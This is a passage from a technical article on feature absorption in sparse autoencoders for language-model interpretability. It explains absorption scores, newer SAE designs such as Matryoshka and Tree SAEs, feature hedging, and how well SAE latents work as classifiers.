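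Engineers who have labels can train a probe instead. Shi and colleagues discuss a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which five supervised methods trained on small synthetic datasets beat SAE latents at detecting 500 named concepts in two Gemma models. The comparison was a little unfair to the SAEs in the smaller model, because the only SAE available came from the version without instruction training. But the result agrees with the spelling tests. SAE latents are therefore of limited use as monitors, since a probe is usually better when labels exist and nobody can measure what a latent misses without them. Unlike probes, though, SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

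Researchers still use SAEs to read transcripts. In June 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. These give a reader far fewer active latents to go through than SAEs that work token by token.

Absorption also complicates the search for circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a task inside a model. Researchers hope to describe a circuit with a few latents. A circuit for spelling E-words could include just one "starts with E" latent if there were no absorption, but with absorption it also needs every latent that has absorbed the letter, such as those for "Europe" and "elephant". Wilken-Smith and his coauthors warn that a circuit may need many more latents than researchers expect.

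### Is the latent only mislabelled?

In the online discussion of the paper, Jiaxing Wu questioned whether absorption is a fault. An SAE without enough latents for every feature might reasonably give some child features their own latents and leave the rest to the parent's latent. On this view, the parent's latent correctly detects "starts with E, except elephant", and the automated methods that researchers use to describe latents mislabel it.

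The reply in the thread was that absorption makes SAEs harder to use however the latents are labeled, with the circuit problem as an example. A more accurate name for the "starts with E" latent would leave all the extra latents in the circuit.

Wu is right that a correct description exists, since the encoder does compute the exception. Such a description would help with monitoring, because an engineer could use it to see which other latents to watch. But someone would first have to find all the exceptions, which requires labels. A shortage of latents can't fully explain absorption, because it also appeared in toy models with one latent for every feature.

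Bloom stressed in the same discussion that the work is about how SAEs obscure what a model does, not about how the model works. The probe finds the "starts with S" direction in words that the main latent misses, so the model represents the first letter of those words as it does for other S words. A researcher who saw only the ablation results for "short" might conclude that Gemma-2-2B has a special mechanism for spelling that word, but the exception exists only in the SAE.

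## Later research: a standard benchmark, new SAE designs and remaining doubts

Chanin and colleagues designed their absorption rate to prove that absorption exists, and it is awkward for comparing SAEs because it works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B and excludes partial absorption. In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned it into one of eight standard tests that researchers can run on any SAE. Bloom is one of the benchmark's five equal first authors. Chanin implemented the absorption test with Demian Till, who had warned in 2024 that sparsity favours latents for combinations of features.

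### The absorption score

The new test finds the main latents for each letter as the old one did, but it has no ablation step. Instead, it measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, which is the latent's activation times the cosine similarity between its decoder column and the probe. The score for a token is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

where M is the total contribution of the main latents and A is the total from all other latents with a positive contribution. The score is zero if the main latents supply at least as much of the direction as the model's own activation contains. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

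Suppose the activation for a word contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction. If the main latent supplies 6 units and two other latents supply 3 and 1, the score is 4/10, or 0.4. This would not count as absorption under the original measure, because the main latent fired. If the main latent were off and the other two supplied 5 units each, the score would be 1. This probably wouldn't count under the original measure either, because neither latent clearly dominates.

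Karvonen and colleagues made these changes after inspecting SAEs by hand and finding that, in some of them, most cases of absorption were partial or involved several absorbing latents. The new test covers every layer, but a high score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction.

The test can also require a minimum cosine similarity, a minimum share of the direction and a maximum number of absorbing latents. The benchmark turns off all three limits (by setting them to −1, 0 and the full size of the SAE), so unrelated latents can raise the score. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the probe, positive or negative, but A counts only positive contributions. For example, a main latent might have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and a contribution just short of the activation's total. Twenty unrelated latents at 0.02,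 each firing as strongly as the main latent, would add up to 0.40 and produce a score of 0.4 with no real absorption.

If such overlaps dominated the results, SAEs with more active latents would score worse. Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite.

### Results by design, width and sparsity

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of several nested SAEs trained together, had the least absorption, and the original ReLU design had the most. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs, and decreased as L0 rose. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. These results agree with the 2024 findings.

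Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but ranked in the lower half for reconstruction at an L0 below 100, where BatchTopK SAEs ranked first. Most SAE designers had looked only at reconstruction and sparsity, and anyone doing so would have rejected the Matryoshka design.

The pattern differed on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think small models represent spelling and other test concepts less robustly, which makes tests that depend on those concepts less informative.

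### How nested training protects general latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Their main SAEs have 65,536 latents and five levels, which use the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up the errors at all five:

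loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A small extra term keeps latents from going permanently silent.)

The two-latent proof shows why this works. Suppose that the inner level has only the parent's latent and the outer level has both latents. When both features are present, the inner reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁, with a squared error of 1 for the missing child and δ² for the missing part of the parent. Full absorption therefore doubles the inner error, from 1 to 2. If both levels also have an L1 penalty with coefficient λ, the part of the loss that depends on δ is

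p₁₁(δ² − 2λδ)

This is lowest at δ = λ, so with a small penalty, the best solution within this family has almost no absorption, whereas an ordinary SAE's best solution has δ = 1.

The protection works only if some level includes the parent's latent but not the child's. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every level includes both, and training again favors absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. The ordinary SAE's parent latents switched off when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's stayed on. The team then compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the same training data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, they found:

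| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested losses increased training time by about 50 percent, which is modest given that they removed about nine-tenths of the measured absorption. Reconstruction was slightly worse, which is unsurprising because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents.

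*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful features in every training run or at every sparsity level.

### The cost of narrow inner levels

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. This fault is different from absorption, and it can affect Matryoshka SAEs because their innermost level is in effect a narrow SAE.

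Their simplest example has a single latent and the same frequencies as the earlier toy models. The parent alone occurs on 20 percent of inputs, and parent and child together on 5 percent. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 whenever the parent is present, and its decoder column is f₁ + cf₂. The average squared error is then

0.20c² + 0.05(1 − c)²

This is lowest at c = 0.2, so the SAE does best by adding a little of "short" to every word that starts with S. In the SAE the team trained, the child's component was about a quarter as large as the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one.

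Hedging and absorption differ in most respects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Features involved | Parent and child | Any correlated pair |
| Latents | One for each feature | None for one of the features |
| Effect on the parent's latent | Stays off on some examples | Carries part of another feature |
| Worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |

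Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training and checked how far the old decoder columns moved along the new ones. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. Absorption would not produce this change, because it alters the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder column.

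Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found some hedging at every width they tried on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far more at widths of 4,096 and below. That range includes the first level of Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, which has 2,048 latents. They conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Weighting the levels' losses differently improved the balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

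The absorption score doesn't measure this drawback. A hedged "starts with S" latent can fire on every S-word and score perfectly, even though its decoder column contains parts of other features. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is therefore good evidence that latents have fewer gaps in where they fire, but not that they mix in less of other features.

### Building relationships into the SAE

Matryoshka training encourages general latents to stay on but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent in the upper layers of a tree to a parent, or to the root if it has none, and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is off. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can't fire without it and so can't fully absorb it. The parent could still fire weakly, or a latent elsewhere in the tree could absorb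 the letter. A nested loss like the Matryoshka one discourages both.

By Dorrell's theorem, an optimal set of latents under an ordinary L1 loss can't include such a pair unless the two are duplicates. Cao and colleagues get these pairs by changing the SAE's design rather than by training it better.

Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so every few thousand steps the training procedure revises it by moving children that have stopped firing to parents with a lot of remaining error. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption scores, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the other two designs. Their main drawback is a high number of latents that never fire.

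Cao and colleagues also found that co-occurrence doesn't reliably show that two latents are related in meaning. One latent for times and days seemed to have a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words. They therefore also require the parent's decoder column to point partly towards the child's concept. By this stricter test, Tree SAEs contained many more parent–child pairs than the other designs.

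In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) question the assumption that each feature is a single direction. In some models, the days of the week lie around a ring, which takes at least two dimensions to describe. An ordinary SAE has to cover the ring with many separate latents. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE sorts its latents into groups, typically of six, and limits the number of active groups instead of the number of active latents. Once a "weekday" group is active, using another of its latents to specify Tuesday doesn't increase the number of active groups, so switching off the part that represents weekdays in general wouldn't reduce it.

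### Is spelling a special case?

Chanin and colleagues' language-model tests all used first letters, which are an unusual kind of feature. Bussmann and colleagues give an example based on word meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

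Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They trained a probe to recognise each family in ordinary text, then checked whether the SAE's main latents for the family missed some of its members. Their SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small all had 24,576 latents, an L0 of about 120 and 300 million tokens of training, though the baselines differed in a few details, such as how the team scaled the inputs. The table gives average absorption in percent:

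| Design | First letters, mean | First letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

"Mean" is a fractional score like SAEBench's, but with stricter thresholds. It counts at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and together they must supply at least 40 percent of the direction. "Full" is how often all the main latents are off while one other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the direction.

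In the three ordinary designs, the main latents were completely off in about a quarter or more of the family examples while another latent carried much of the family's direction. This is fairly strong evidence that absorption isn't limited to spelling. It is weaker than the "short" experiment in one way, because without ablation it doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The cause may also differ. If weekdays form a ring, some of the gaps could come from covering a curved shape with straight directions, even without a hierarchy.

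The subspace-aware SAE's advantage on families comes partly from the scoring. Dalili and Mahdavi score each group of six latents as one unit but score the other SAEs one latent at a time, so any absorption within a group goes uncounted. When they reduced the groups to two latents, mean family absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 percent, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4. The first-letter comparison is fairer because it scores single latents in every design. On that test, the smaller groups raised mean absorption only from 11.3 to 13.9 percent.

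The new design also has drawbacks. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, the subspace-aware SAE preserved 98.7 percent of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6 percent for the others. A language model described the subspace-aware SAE's groups with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 86 to 88 percent for ordinary latents. A group that covers days, months and seasons is harder to describe than a latent for one of them.

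### How far to trust the scores

In the same table, Matryoshka SAEs had the worst first-letter absorption of the four designs, although Cao and colleagues had found them better than TopK SAEs on the same model. The studies used different layers, sparsity levels and scoring rules. The scoring rule clearly matters. At an L0 of 60, within the range that Cao and colleagues tested, Dalili and Mahdavi's Matryoshka SAE was worse than TopK on mean absorption (17.9 against 11.6 percent) but better on full absorption (19.3 against 22.0 percent).

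Absorption also rose with L0, whereas in SAEBench it fell, as the theory predicts. As L0 increased from 60 to 240, mean first-letter absorption rose from 9.1 to 32.4 percent in BatchTopK SAEs and from 17.9 to 52.1 percent in Matryoshka SAEs. GPT-2 Small is about the size of Pythia-160M, so Karvonen and colleagues' warning about small models may apply here too. The Gemma results are probably a better guide to larger models, but the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is less general than the 0.05 score suggests.

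Random variation seems too small to explain the disagreement. Dalili and Mahdavi's mean first-letter scores at this width had standard deviations of 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points across three random seeds, well below the 12-point gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK at an L0 of 120. The family scores were less stable. TopK's mean of 52.7 percent had a standard deviation of 18 points, so small differences between designs on that test mean little.

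Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some of SAEBench's scores are noisy because the tests cover only a few labelled concepts. They say absorption is among the scores that still clearly separate the designs, with Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30 to 40 percent.

### SAE latents as classifiers

Absorption matters most to people who want to use latents as detectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested this use directly on a collection of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The team compared probes trained on SAE latents with five ordinary methods trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, then repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

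They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already has the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either, although they had seemed more likely to help there because a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. When the test examples differed systematically from the training data, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

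Kantamneni and colleagues cite absorption as a known weakness of SAEs but do not attribute the results of these comparisons to it. They considered instead whether the probes failed on shifted data because they relied on misleading latents or because relevant latents stopped working on the new data. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant improved performance on two of the three tasks they examined.

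Absorption could still contribute, since a probe will miss examples if it lacks the latents that absorbed them. But these probes used 16 or 128 latents, so they could include some of the absorbing latents along with the main one. The results are therefore a weaker test of absorption than the single-latent comparisons on spelling. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised methods, but no experiment has yet measured how much of the gap is due to hedging and how much to absorption.
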